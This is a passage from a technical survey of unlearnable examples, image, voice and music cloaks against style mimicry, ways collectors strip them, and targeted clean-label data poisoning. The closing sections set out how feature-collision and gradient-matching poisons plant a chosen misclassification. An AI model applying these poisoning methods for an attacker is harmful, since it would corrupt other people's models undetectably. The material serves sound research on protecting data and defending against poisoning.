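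Although a linear classifier cannot recognize shapes or objects, this noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. Computing it for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for error-minimizing noise and 11 hours for error-maximizing noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise from random training images to unaltered test images, the network predicted the noise's label 96.36% of the time, regardless of what the image showed.

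They go further and argue that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. Their evidence is that networks trained partly on perturbed images were more vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method, which works best on nearly linear models. All eight kinds of noise they tested had this effect. But this is an indirect measure of linearity, because a network can become easier to attack for other reasons.

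Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, argue that linear shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 images still classify over 30% of clean test images correctly, while deep networks can fall to about 10%. Some effective noise also isn't linearly separable, such as autoregressive noise, which computes the change to each pixel from the changes to its neighbours.

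They propose mutual information as a better measure. The mutual information of two quantities A and B is

I(A, B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is what remains of it once B is known. Zhu and colleagues estimated this for a network's internal features of clean images and of their perturbed versions. The estimate was 0.712 for clean data, 0.675 with random noise and 0.640 with error-minimizing noise. Across the methods they tested, larger drops in mutual information tended to go with larger drops in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). Both drops were also larger in deeper networks.

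Zhu and colleagues then designed noise to lower the mutual information. Estimating it directly is difficult, so they proved an upper bound that falls when features within a class vary less, and designed the noise to reduce that variation. With this noise, the estimated mutual information was 0.497, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 9.95%.

This success supports using mutual information to design noise, but it is weaker evidence about why the noise works, because a network that relied only on the noise would also have features containing little information about the clean image. The mutual information and shortcut explanations are therefore compatible if the shortcut can be nonlinear. In Liu and colleagues' test with swapped noise, the predictions of networks trained on autoregressive noise followed the noise 99.52% of the time, although a linear classifier separates that noise poorly. Robust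 error-minimizing noise, a variant designed to resist adversarial training, fits less well, because the predictions of networks trained on it followed the swapped noise only about 18% of the time.

### Compression, greyscale and adversarial training

A shortcut works only if it survives whatever the collector does to the images before training. In 2023, *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, by Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson, showed that simple compression is an effective countermeasure. The method converts the images to greyscale, applies JPEG compression or reduces the number of brightness levels, depending on the noise.

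Jinlin Liu's group, which developed the linear-classifier noise, later tested such countermeasures on many kinds of noise. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on perturbed ones.

| Noise in the training images | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG at quality 10 | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.45% | 88.84% | 83.90% | 80.59% |
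| Error-minimizing | 24.82% | 89.15% | 80.94% | 80.21% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 23.24% | 69.35% | 82.79% | 82.67% |
| Error-maximizing, fixed target classes | 19.11% | 19.38% | 83.14% | 77.77% |
| From a linear classifier | 12.87% | 17.01% | 76.71% | 79.25% |

Greyscale conversion alone defeated error-minimizing noise, which suggests this noise depends on differences between the colour channels. Greyscale conversion had almost no effect on error-maximizing noise, but strong JPEG compression restored most of the accuracy with every method in the table. However, compression this strong lowers accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points even on data without noise. At a moderate JPEG quality of 50, the network reached 78.69% accuracy with error-maximizing noise but only 50.87% with linear-classifier noise.

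Adversarial training works because each clean image lies close to its published version. If the noise is at most 8/255, a network trained to give the same answer everywhere within 8/255 of the published image must also classify the clean image correctly. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, sometimes severely. Fowl and colleagues note that it reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet data from 76.13% to 47.91%.

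*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds by minimizing the loss that adversarial training uses. Writing the collector's own perturbation as ρ and its budget as r, the problem becomes

minimize over θ the average of [ minimum over δ of ( maximum over ‖ρ‖∞ ≤ r of loss(θ, x + δ + ρ, y) ) ]

so the noise has to keep the loss low even after the collector perturbs the image again. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this noise held accuracy to 29.01% when the collector trained with a budget of 2/255, and to 42.84% at 4/255. At 8/255 the protection was gone. Making the noise larger than the collector's budget is another option, but not a very effective one. Huang and colleagues raised theirs to 24/255, three times the usual limit, and adversarial training at 8/255 still reached 79%.

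A collector can also search for countermeasures automatically, as in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026). The method first trains a network on the protected images so that it relies on the shortcut. It then uses gradients to find combinations of up to 18 ordinary image operations, such as blurring and shearing, that raise this network's loss most. An operation that raises the loss a lot has probably damaged the shortcut. Training a new ResNet-18 with these operations gave 80.0% accuracy on data with error-minimizing noise, compared with 77.29% when the operations were chosen at random. On two other kinds of noise, random choice did better. Liu and colleagues reached 89.15% with simple greyscale conversion, though in a different set-up, which suggests that a collector may not need such an elaborate search for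 older kinds of noise.

### Networks that already know something

Most early tests started the collector's network from random weights. In practice, people often start with a network already trained on a large dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that such pretraining alone removes much of the protection. With the class-wise form of error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 reached 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from random weights and 61.82% after pretraining on ImageNet. Without noise, the pretrained network reached 84.10% under the same settings. With noise from another method, designed to transfer between networks and datasets, pretraining raised accuracy from 10.67% to 82.72%.

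A pretrained network already has features for the visible content, so it needs few updates to use it. Li and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Each replacement made the noise more effective.

The protection seems to depend most on the early layers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, kept some of ResNet-18's four blocks frozen at their pretrained weights and trained the rest on protected data. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79.27% when the first two blocks were frozen and 12.41% when the last two were. Frozen early layers can't learn to detect the noise, so they pass on mainly the features they learned from natural images.

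Even networks trained from scratch on protected data may learn more than their accuracy suggests. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Pedro Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the features of such networks and retrained only the final layer on some clean images. Accuracy on new images became high, so the networks had learned useful features but had given them too little weight. Low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the data is unusable. The same paper showed that when the added pattern is linearly separable, a collector can train a linear classifier to find it and then remove it from the images.

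### Newer kinds of noise

Li and colleagues' answer to pretraining, BAIT, requires the noise to overrule what the network knows. They write δᵢ for the noise belonging to class i. While a pretrained surrogate learns to label images of class i with noise δᵢ correctly, the program adjusts the noise of every other class j to solve

minimize over δⱼ the average of loss(θ, x + δⱼ, j), for images x of class i

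The noise for "truck" must therefore make a network classify a picture of a dog as a truck, even if the network can recognise dogs. The program starts with wrong classes to which the network assigns relatively high probability and ends with the least probable ones.

BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% accuracy. JPEG compression raised this to only 27.48% at quality 20 but to 68.08% at quality 10, compared with 73.95% on compressed clean images. In these tests, the owner computed the noise on the same pretrained network that the collector used. BAIT also worked fairly well when the collector's ResNet-18 had been pretrained on other data, holding accuracy to 20.58% and 9.75%. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about the general approach, because noise they computed for one set of pretrained weights transferred poorly to others.

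Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, address a weakness to blurring. They found that a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, greatly weakens older kinds of noise. Their program removes a random band of detail from the perturbed image at each step, from coarse to fine, and requires the remaining noise to keep the training loss low. It also rewards noise that is spread across all levels of detail, by maximizing the entropy

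H(δ) = −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v)

where P(u, v) is the share of the noise's energy at one spatial frequency. The result remained effective under the low-pass filter.

All these claims rest only on the countermeasures that someone has tried. Zhang and colleagues find the same problem with protective perturbations in general, since researchers have tested most of them mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, which Derui Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, describes a certified variant that calculates an upper limit on the accuracy a collector can reach. It adapts randomized smoothing by adding random noise to a network's weights instead of its inputs. The guarantee covers only networks whose weights are close enough to those of a reference network, so a collector can exceed the limit by training a network whose weights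 end up farther away.

Researchers have also extended the idea to text. One method inserts rare words that are typical of a task, so that a language model learns to rely on them. *TextCloak* (2026) applies unlearnable examples to the data used to fine-tune large language models to follow instructions and reason.

### When only some of the data is perturbed

In the results so far, every training image carries the noise. Huang and colleagues also perturbed only part of CIFAR-10 and compared training on the full dataset with training on the clean part alone. The figures are for noise computed separately for each image.

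| Share of images perturbed | Accuracy when trained on all images | Accuracy when trained on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

Even with 80% of the images perturbed, the network was slightly more accurate than one trained on the remaining clean images alone. Accuracy drops sharply only when hardly any clean images are left. Fowl and colleagues found a similar pattern with error-maximizing noise. With half of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% for the clean half alone. Liu and colleagues estimated that adding 45,000 images with their noise to 5,000 clean ones helped less than adding another 5,000 clean ones would.

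They also offer a derivation. Let a share α of the images be perturbed, let g꜀ and gᵤ be the gradients of the average loss on the clean and perturbed images with respect to the weights, and let η be the size of a training step. One small step changes the loss on the clean images by about

−η · g꜀ · [ αgᵤ + (1 − α)g꜀ ]

If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero, which leaves

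−η(1 − α)‖g꜀‖²

The loss on clean images therefore still falls, only more slowly. With 80% of the images perturbed, each step lowers the loss a fifth as much as it would on clean data, but the noise does not push the network in a wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues assume that the two gradients are at right angles throughout training, but their measurements support this only after several epochs. Before training, the cosine similarity of the gradients was between 0.62 and 0.73 for every method. It was close to 1 for some methods in the next two epochs, and fell to about zero by the tenth. The perturbed images may therefore help a little early in training, which fits the small gains in the table. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity on networks trained entirely on protected data, so the argument for mixed data is still partly an assumption.

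If one person's pictures end up in a large general dataset, perturbing them has about the same effect as withholding them. The pictures contribute little to the model unless the collector removes the noise, but the model works almost as well without them, so a classifier trained on millions of dog photographs will still recognise this person's dog.

The noise can protect a person better when the classifier treats that person as a separate class. Huang and colleagues perturbed all the training photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The resulting classifier correctly identified these 50 people in 16% of new photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8%. But when Huang and colleagues used the same network to judge whether two photos showed the same person, it still worked well for the 50, because the clean photos of the other 10,525 people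 were enough to train a good feature extractor. Most face recognition systems match faces in this way, so unlearnable examples protect an individual from them even less reliably than a cloak does.

The owner of a whole dataset can protect it more effectively, because they can perturb every image before release. When Huang and colleagues perturbed an entire face dataset, the network trained on it matched faces little better than chance. An owner can also protect a single category. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise on only the bird pictures failed to recognise birds but still learned the other nine classes. Error-minimizing noise requires the whole collection at once, so a platform that receives new pictures every day may prefer error-maximizing noise, which it can add to each picture separately using a network it has already trained.

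Adding noise to every image in a dataset helps only if the collector can't find similar clean images elsewhere. A collector who wants pictures of dogs can get them from many other sources, and any copy of the dataset made before the owner added the noise would also work. The method is better suited to rare material, such as a hospital's scans of an unusual disease, if no clean copy has ever left the hospital. Even then, the protection has to withstand compression, adversarial training and whatever pretrained network the collector starts from.

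## Cloaking artworks, voices and music against imitation

Unlearnable examples do little when they make up only part of a large training set. Artists are in a better position because someone copying a living artist's style usually fine-tunes an image generator on that artist's work alone. The artist can therefore cloak most of the images used.

The first well-known case of AI being used to copy an artist's style came in 2022, when a Reddit user trained a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it publicly. Websites soon hosted many such models, and some companies sold style copying as a service. Shan and colleagues, who developed the cloaking tool Glaze, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, and 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and about half of these had already cut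 back or expected to. But artists find customers by showing their work, and 55% of those cutting back thought it would significantly hurt their careers. Many objected less to AI art than to companies using their pictures without permission or payment. Artists' own networks distributed the survey, so it probably overrepresents people who were already worried.

### How Glaze works

Face cloaks such as Fawkes and LowKey protect artworks poorly, even when the perturbation is highly visible. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, but an image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so they also record objects, positions and colours. A cloak that shifts all of these at once wastes most of its perturbation budget on features unrelated to style.

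Nobody has a formula for artistic style, so Glaze uses an image generator to isolate it:

1. The program picks a target style. It averages the features of the artist's works and compares the result with 1,119 candidate styles, such as impressionist painting by Monet. It then chooses at random among the candidates whose distance from the artist lies between the 50th and 75th percentiles.
2. For each artwork x, Stable Diffusion makes a copy in the target style T, written Ω(x, T). The copy keeps the subject and the composition.
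3. The program searches for a perturbation δ that makes the original's features resemble the copy's, while keeping the visible change below a limit p.

The target style is therefore clearly different from the artist's own, but not among the most distant. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain that a style too far from the artist's would cause too much visual noise. Artists get the best protection if they use the same target for all their work.

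Suppose a feature space had one number for the subject and one for the style. A charcoal portrait might be at (0.9, 0.2) and a copy of it in Van Gogh's style at (0.9, 0.8). Moving the portrait towards the copy changes only the second number, so the whole perturbation budget is used to change the style.

The search minimizes

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

where Φ is the feature extractor, LPIPS is the perceptual distance between the original and the cloaked picture, and α sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. The second term is zero as long as LPIPS stays below p. Some later accounts get the direction wrong. Martin and colleagues write that Glaze maximizes the distance between the artwork and the style-transferred copy, which would push the picture away from the target style. Cloaking one picture took 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

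A mimic who fine-tunes a generator on such pictures teaches it to associate the artist's name with a style somewhere between the real one and the target. Shan and colleagues argue that even a small shift helps, because any shift in a generator's features changes the picture it produces, whereas a face recogniser gives the same name until its features cross a boundary. A copied style also has to look good to be useful, and a realistic portrait with traces of thick Van Gogh brushstrokes may not.

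### How artists rated the protection

Shan and colleagues imitated 195 historical artists and four working artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces. For each artist, they fine-tuned a generator on 80% of the pieces and used it to make new pictures. Artists in the survey then saw four imitations next to four originals and rated on a five-point scale how well the protection had worked. The table shows how often they chose "successful" or "very successful" when the generator was Stable Diffusion.

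| Artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Four working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |

Historical artists were slightly harder to protect, probably because Stable Diffusion had learned their styles in its original training. The protection rating was also over 90% when the artist and the mimic used different feature extractors, and 92% against scenario.gg, a commercial service that does not disclose its method.

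The ratings conflate a wrong style with a bad picture. When the mimic used a weaker generator, DALL·E-mega, raters judged the protection successful about 30% of the time even without a cloak. This matters most for tests of countermeasures. The rated success of the protection stayed above 85% when mimics added noise to the cloaked pictures, compressed them or tried to train a robust model, but partly because these steps also spoiled the imitations. Hönig and colleagues and a tool called LightShed have since removed the cloaks more cleanly.

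Established artists have another problem, because many of their uncloaked works are already in circulation. When only a quarter of the training pictures were cloaked, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. Partial cloaking can work here because a fine-tuned generator blends everything it learns from, whereas a single leaked photo can defeat a face cloak. Over 40% of the surveyed artists with work online expected the pieces they added within a year to make up more than a fifth of their total. Most (81%) said their style had changed over their career, and half of these were less concerned about theft of their old styles. But Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a mimic can still copy an established artist from older work alone.

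### Raising the model's own loss

Glaze leads the generator towards a particular wrong style. AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, published at about the same time, has no target and simply makes the picture as hard as possible for the generator to model. Ideally, it would minimize the probability that the model assigns to the picture. Nobody can compute this probability directly, but the model's training loss gives a bound on it, so AdvDM raises that loss instead:

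maximize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average of ‖n − n̂(x + δ, n, t)‖²

Here n is random noise, t is how much of it the program mixes into the picture, and n̂ is the network's estimate of n. AdvDM draws a new n and t at each step of its gradient search. With the default 40 steps, one picture takes about six seconds.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect with Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the subject without changing the model's weights. They scored the results by precision, which is roughly the share of generated pictures that closely resemble the training pictures. For photographs of aeroplanes, precision fell from 66% without a cloak to 30% at a budget of 2/255, 9% at 4/255 and 4% at 8/255. For art, they imitated ten painters from 20 pictures each but reported the results only as sample images, so AdvDM's figures are better evidence about objects than about styles.

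DreamBooth is harder to disrupt, because it changes the model's weights while it learns from the cloaked pictures. A perturbation that raises the loss of the original model may no longer do so after fine-tuning. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, deal with this by simulating the mimic. They start with a surrogate generator and repeat three steps:

1. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on clean photos of the person.
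2. Adjust the perturbations so that they raise the copy's loss.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos.

The surrogate thus comes to resemble a model that a mimic would train on cloaked pictures. The method is structured much like adversarial training, except that its purpose is to keep the model from learning.

Anti-DreamBooth protects faces, and Le and colleagues tested it on 100 people from two datasets, with four photos of each person. On one dataset, a face detector found no face in 63% of the pictures generated from cloaked photos, compared with 7% without a cloak. Where it found a face, the average similarity to the real person was 0.33 with the cloak and 0.63 without. The cloak was much weaker on the other dataset, where similarity fell only from 0.68 to 0.50. When 40 people looked at sets of six generated pictures, they recognised the right person in an average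 of 3.7 pictures per set without a cloak and 1.2 with one.

Leaked clean photos weakened the protection more here than in the Glaze study. With one clean photo among the four, similarity rose to 0.43, and with three it was 0.61, almost the same as with no protection. The two studies used different measures, but a likeness may also be easier to recover than a style. Saving the cloaked photos as JPEGs at quality 50 brought similarity back up to 0.56, a larger effect than Le and colleagues suggest when they write that compression "slightly weakens the defense".

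### Attacking the image encoder

Stable Diffusion compresses every picture with an image encoder before doing anything else, which gives a cloak a simpler target. PhotoGuard, from Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, uses it to protect photographs against editing. There is no fine-tuning in this case, so the cloak works by evasion and not by poisoning. The basic version solves

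minimize over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ‖E(x + δ) − z‖²

where E is the encoder and z is its description of some other picture, such as a plain grey one. The generator then edits what it takes to be a grey image. It still follows the prompt, however. Asked to turn two men watching tennis into a wedding photo, it produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

A second version uses a perturbation designed to make the final edited picture come out grey after all the denoising steps. This also stops the generator from following the prompt, so the wedding suits disappear. But it requires gradients through the whole process, which did not fit in the 40 gigabytes of memory on Salman and colleagues' largest graphics card, so they computed gradients through only a few steps. They compared 60 edits of cloaked pictures with the same edits of the originals, using SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The score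 was 0.75 when the perturbation was random noise, 0.58 for the encoder version and 0.50 for the second version.

Shan and colleagues thought PhotoGuard unsuitable against style mimicry because it is meant to erase everything in the picture at once. Later tests on fine-tuned models suggest that they were too pessimistic, and for some artworks PhotoGuard is the best of several methods. How well it protects against editing is less certain, since it was designed for models whose weights are public. *MIRAGE* (2026) identifies protection against commercial editors that outsiders can't inspect as a gap in earlier work.

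Mist combines both ideas. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, search for the perturbation that maximizes

w · (the generator's training loss) − ‖E(y) − E(x + δ)‖

so it raises AdvDM's loss while pulling the encoder's description towards that of a target picture y. Targets with strong contrast worked better than a black image, and the default is a dense pattern of the word "MIST". Liang and Wu tested each part separately on paintings by Van Gogh, with a budget of 17/255. The table shows the precision of the imitations, so lower figures mean better protection. In the columns marked "cropped", the mimic first cut 64 pixels from each side and enlarged the rest to the original size.

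| Part of the model attacked | Textual Inversion | Textual Inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Encoder | 4% | 72% | 26% | 58% |
| Training loss | 2% | 18% | 38% | 96% |
| Both (default setting) | 22% | 44% | 10% | 72% |

Raising the training loss worked best against Textual Inversion, which leaves the attacked network unchanged. DreamBooth changes that network but normally not the encoder, so the encoder attack works better there. Combining the two attacks is a compromise for artists who don't know which method a mimic will use. Liang and Wu also conclude from sample pictures that Mist was the only cloak they tested that survived cropping. Their figures are less favourable, since cropping raised precision under DreamBooth from 10% to 72%. Each figure comes from only 50 generated pictures, and they could not fully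 explain why the results varied so irregularly with the weight w.

### How much visible texture artists accept

These cloaks are faint but not always invisible. Shan and colleagues showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of original and cloaked works and asked whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. At a cloak strength of p = 0.05, more than 92% were willing or very willing. Weakening the cloak to p = 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%. At p = 0.2, where the texture is clearly visible, 32.8% were still willing.

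The stronger cloak adds little protection. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the share of ratings that counted the protection as successful from 93.3% to 96.1%. Artists who accepted visible texture mostly did so because they feared losing their style, and one wrote, "I am willing to sacrifice a bit image quality for protection." More than 80% already added watermarks to their pictures or posted them at reduced resolution, so they were used to publishing lower-quality versions of their work.

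Anti-DreamBooth gains more from a stronger perturbation. Doubling its default budget reduced the generated images' similarity to the real person from 0.33 to 0.21, but nearly doubled the protected photo's LPIPS distance from the original, from 0.21 to 0.40. Martin and colleagues describe Mist's texture as more noticeable than Glaze's and note that its makers have tested it less with artists.

In *My Art My Choice*, Rhodes, Bhagat and colleagues (2023) trained a network that adds the cloak directly, at several strengths from which the artist can choose. At the 50% setting, the artwork remained recognisable while the generator's output changed greatly. At 90%, the protected picture no longer looked like the original. They assumed that the mimic knows nothing about the protection, which is a weak test for any published tool.

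Glaze's makers released it for Mac and Windows in March 2023 and counted more than 740,000 downloads by June. In the survey, 88% of respondents had said they would like to use it. The download count doesn't show how many pictures artists cloaked or whether mimics trained on them.

### Voices and music

Voice-cloning programs can imitate a speaker from a short recording. Many use an encoder that describes the voice as a list of numbers, which a synthesizer combines with any text. AntiFake, which Zhiyuan Yu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis published in 2023, perturbs a recording so that this description no longer matches the speaker. People still hear the speaker in the altered recording, but a synthesizer that learns from it produces someone else's voice. Like LowKey, AntiFake computes the perturbation on several encoders at once to help it transfer.

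Yu and colleagues tested AntiFake on five speech synthesizers and reported a protection rate of over 95%, including on models not used to compute the perturbation. They also had 24 people try the tool, enough to find obvious usability problems but too few to show how much added noise most speakers would tolerate. The Glaze survey polled over a thousand artists on the equivalent question about artworks.

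HarmonyCloak, by Syed Irfan Ali Meerza, Lichao Sun and Jian Liu, protects instrumental music with the error-minimizing noise that Huang and colleagues had developed for images. It relies on masking to keep the noise inaudible, so the noise must change with the music from moment to moment.

In tests with three music generators and 31 listeners, the listeners rated cloaked and original pieces about equally, but generators trained on cloaked pieces produced clearly worse music. With this kind of noise, as with unlearnable images, cloaked songs that enter a large mixed collection may contribute nothing to training, but they would probably not make the generator worse. MP3 compression may also remove some of the noise, because it discards detail in the same places where masking hides it.

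### Predicting protection for each artwork

An average success rate tells an artist little about a particular picture. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, measured how much protection varies. They cloaked 300 artworks with six methods, including AdvDM and PhotoGuard but not Glaze, at nine strengths from 2/255 to 18/255. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each cloaked picture separately and scored the protection as

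s = (Sₒ − Sₚ) / (Sₒ − S_b)

The three values measure how closely generated pictures match the artwork's style. Sₒ is the match after fine-tuning on the original, Sₚ after fine-tuning on the cloaked version, and S_b with no fine-tuning. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4. A score of 0 means the cloak had no effect, and 1 means the mimic gained nothing from the picture. On the main style measure, a panel of five raters chose 0.4 as the score at which about half of the imitations had failed, although their individual answers ranged from 0.35 to 0.6.

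Scores varied widely between artworks even when the method and strength were the same. The spread was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the variation from repeating the fine-tuning with different random numbers. It shrank by only 10% to 19% when Kang and colleagues compared artworks whose perturbations were equally visible. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others.

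Cloaks protect some artworks better than others partly because of texture. The average score was 0.17 lower for the quarter of artworks with the most complex texture than for the quarter with the simplest. But at the same pixel budget, a cloak is more visible on simple pictures, so a single setting tends to mark the easy artworks more than necessary and protect the hard ones too little. A set that included many flat designs and modern digital works was harder to protect than historical paintings, and most of this gap remained after correcting for texture. Hönig and colleagues had suggested that some artists only seem well protected because generators imitate them badly even without a cloak. Kang and colleagues allowed for this in their score by also measuring imitation of the uncloaked original, and still found large differences.

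Their tool, PATINA, predicts the score before the artist posts anything. It applies a short trial cloak with AdvDM and records properties of the artwork, how the search progresses and how unmodified models respond to the result. One of the most useful signals comes from having a generator lightly redraw the cloaked picture, which previews what fine-tuning would learn. From these signals, PATINA estimates how much protection each of the 54 combinations of method and strength would give, then picks the weakest that should be sufficient. This takes about 28% of the computation of one fine-tuning run.

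When every artwork had the same setting, 17.8% fell short of the 0.4 threshold. PATINA's choices reduced that share to 3.8% at the same average visibility, and from 48.4% to 3.0% among the hardest quarter of artworks. The improvement was smaller under a stricter threshold, at which about 80% of imitations fail, with the share falling from 34.5% to 22.8%.

PATINA also warns artists when no available cloak is likely to be enough. Warnings became common when the mimic first cleaned the picture with Hönig and colleagues' method, with 48% of the artworks receiving one. Only a third of the artworks with warnings passed the threshold even at the highest strength, compared with 74% of the others. The predictions also worked fairly well for other versions of Stable Diffusion once Kang and colleagues had adjusted them with sample results from each version. It is not yet known whether they hold for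 newer generators with a different design, such as Flux and Qwen-Image, and few researchers have developed cloaks for those models.

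## Poisoning a model so that it learns a chosen error

Unlearnable examples lower a classifier's accuracy on everything, so the collector notices the damage as soon as they test the model. Targeted poisoning leaves almost all of the model's answers unchanged and plants one error that the poisoner chose. Security researchers call general damage an availability attack and a planted error an integrity attack.

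*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer that wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't use evasion because it can't alter the competitor's emails. But it can send its own emails to people at the company, and the filter may later train on them.

### Poison that passes inspection

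An attacker who controls the labels can easily plant an error. To make a classifier call a particular fish a dog, they add the picture of the fish to the training data with the label "dog". But anyone who checks the data can spot the mislabelled fish and delete it. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned picture shows a dog and has the label "dog", so the checker finds nothing wrong. The attacker also needs no access to the labelling, and can post the picture on a website and wait for someone to collect it.

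Imperceptibility serves a different purpose in poisoning than in a cloak. The poisoned picture only has to get past a checker who has no original to compare it with and may look at thousands of pictures in a row.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues start with a target picture t, such as one particular fish, and a base picture b from the class they want the fish to join. They then look for the picture x that minimizes

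‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f is the network's description of a picture just before it computes the class scores. The first term pulls the poisoned picture towards the fish in feature space, the second keeps it looking like the dog, and β sets the balance.

Suppose the feature space has one number for fur and one for fins. Most dogs lie near (0.9, 0.1), and the target fish lies at (0.1, 0.9). The poisoned picture looks like a dog but lies at (0.15, 0.85). Training has to move the boundary between the classes until this point is on the dog side, and the fish is so close that it usually ends up there too. The poisoner never alters the picture of the fish, which is not in the training data.

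The first experiment used Inception v3 as a fixed feature extractor and retrained only its last layer, on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned picture. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times, each time with a different target, and the attack always worked. The retrained model typically misclassified the target with more than 99% confidence, while its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack still worked every time when pixel values could change by at most 2 steps out of 255.

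These conditions favoured the poisoner, who had the extractor's exact weights. The last layer also had 2,048 adjustable weights for only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture perfectly, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% success is not generally possible.

A single poisoned picture failed when training could change the whole network. In a test on CIFAR-10, the network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned frog was back among the other frogs, and the target aeroplane stayed with the aeroplanes. Training on the poisoned picture with its correct label repaired the flaw in the network's features that the collision had exploited, much as adversarial training does.

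Shafahi and colleagues got around this with about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target. At an opacity of 30%, a pixel with a value of 100 in the base picture and 200 in the target becomes 130. This change of 30 steps is much larger than the usual limit of 8, but they judged that an unsuspecting labeller would still label such a small picture a frog. With 50 poisoned pictures, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 53% with randomly chosen targets and 70% with targets that were already hard for the network to classify.

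### Gradient matching

Feature collision requires an existing feature space. A network that starts from random weights hasn't learned one yet, so the poisoner can't know where the target will end up in it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using gradients instead of features.

Their reasoning starts with what the poisoner would do if nobody checked the labels, which is to add the target picture with the wrong label. During training, that picture would push the weights in a certain direction, given by its gradient gₜ. The poisoner can't add it, but can perturb other pictures so that their combined gradient gₚ points the same way. A small training step of size η on the poisoned pictures then changes the loss for the wrong answer by about

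−η · gₜ · gₚ

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so the loss falls and the wrong answer becomes more likely. In gradient matching, the poisoner chooses the angle between the gradients. Jinlin Liu's group found that unlearnable images come to produce gradients at right angles to those of clean images, which helps explain why the unlearnable ones have so little effect in a mixed dataset.

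The gradients change throughout training, but the poisoner can compute them for only one set of weights, those of a network already trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attack steadily lowers the loss for the wrong answer if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough. They could not prove that the gradients stay aligned, but in their measurements the alignment remained positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

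On ImageNet, the attack made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the chosen picture 80% of the time. It perturbed 0.05% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so 0.05% is about 640 images, or half of a typical class. All the poisoned images come from the class that the target is supposed to join, so making the network call a particular otter a Labrador would require perturbing about half of the Labrador images. Computing the perturbations took less than four hours on a graphics card, while the best earlier method would have needed over 500 days.

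A comparison on CIFAR-10 shows how often each attack succeeded when it could perturb 1% of the training images by up to 8/255 and the network started from random weights.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Gradient matching, computed on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, computed on six networks of all three designs | 49% | 38% | 35% |

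As with evasion, using several surrogates helps most when the target network's design differs from the first surrogate's. Poisoning also works better when the poisoner allows for ordinary image processing. In a test with a budget of 16/255, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the network's owner randomly cropped and shifted the training images, but recovered to 91% when the poisoner had allowed for these changes.

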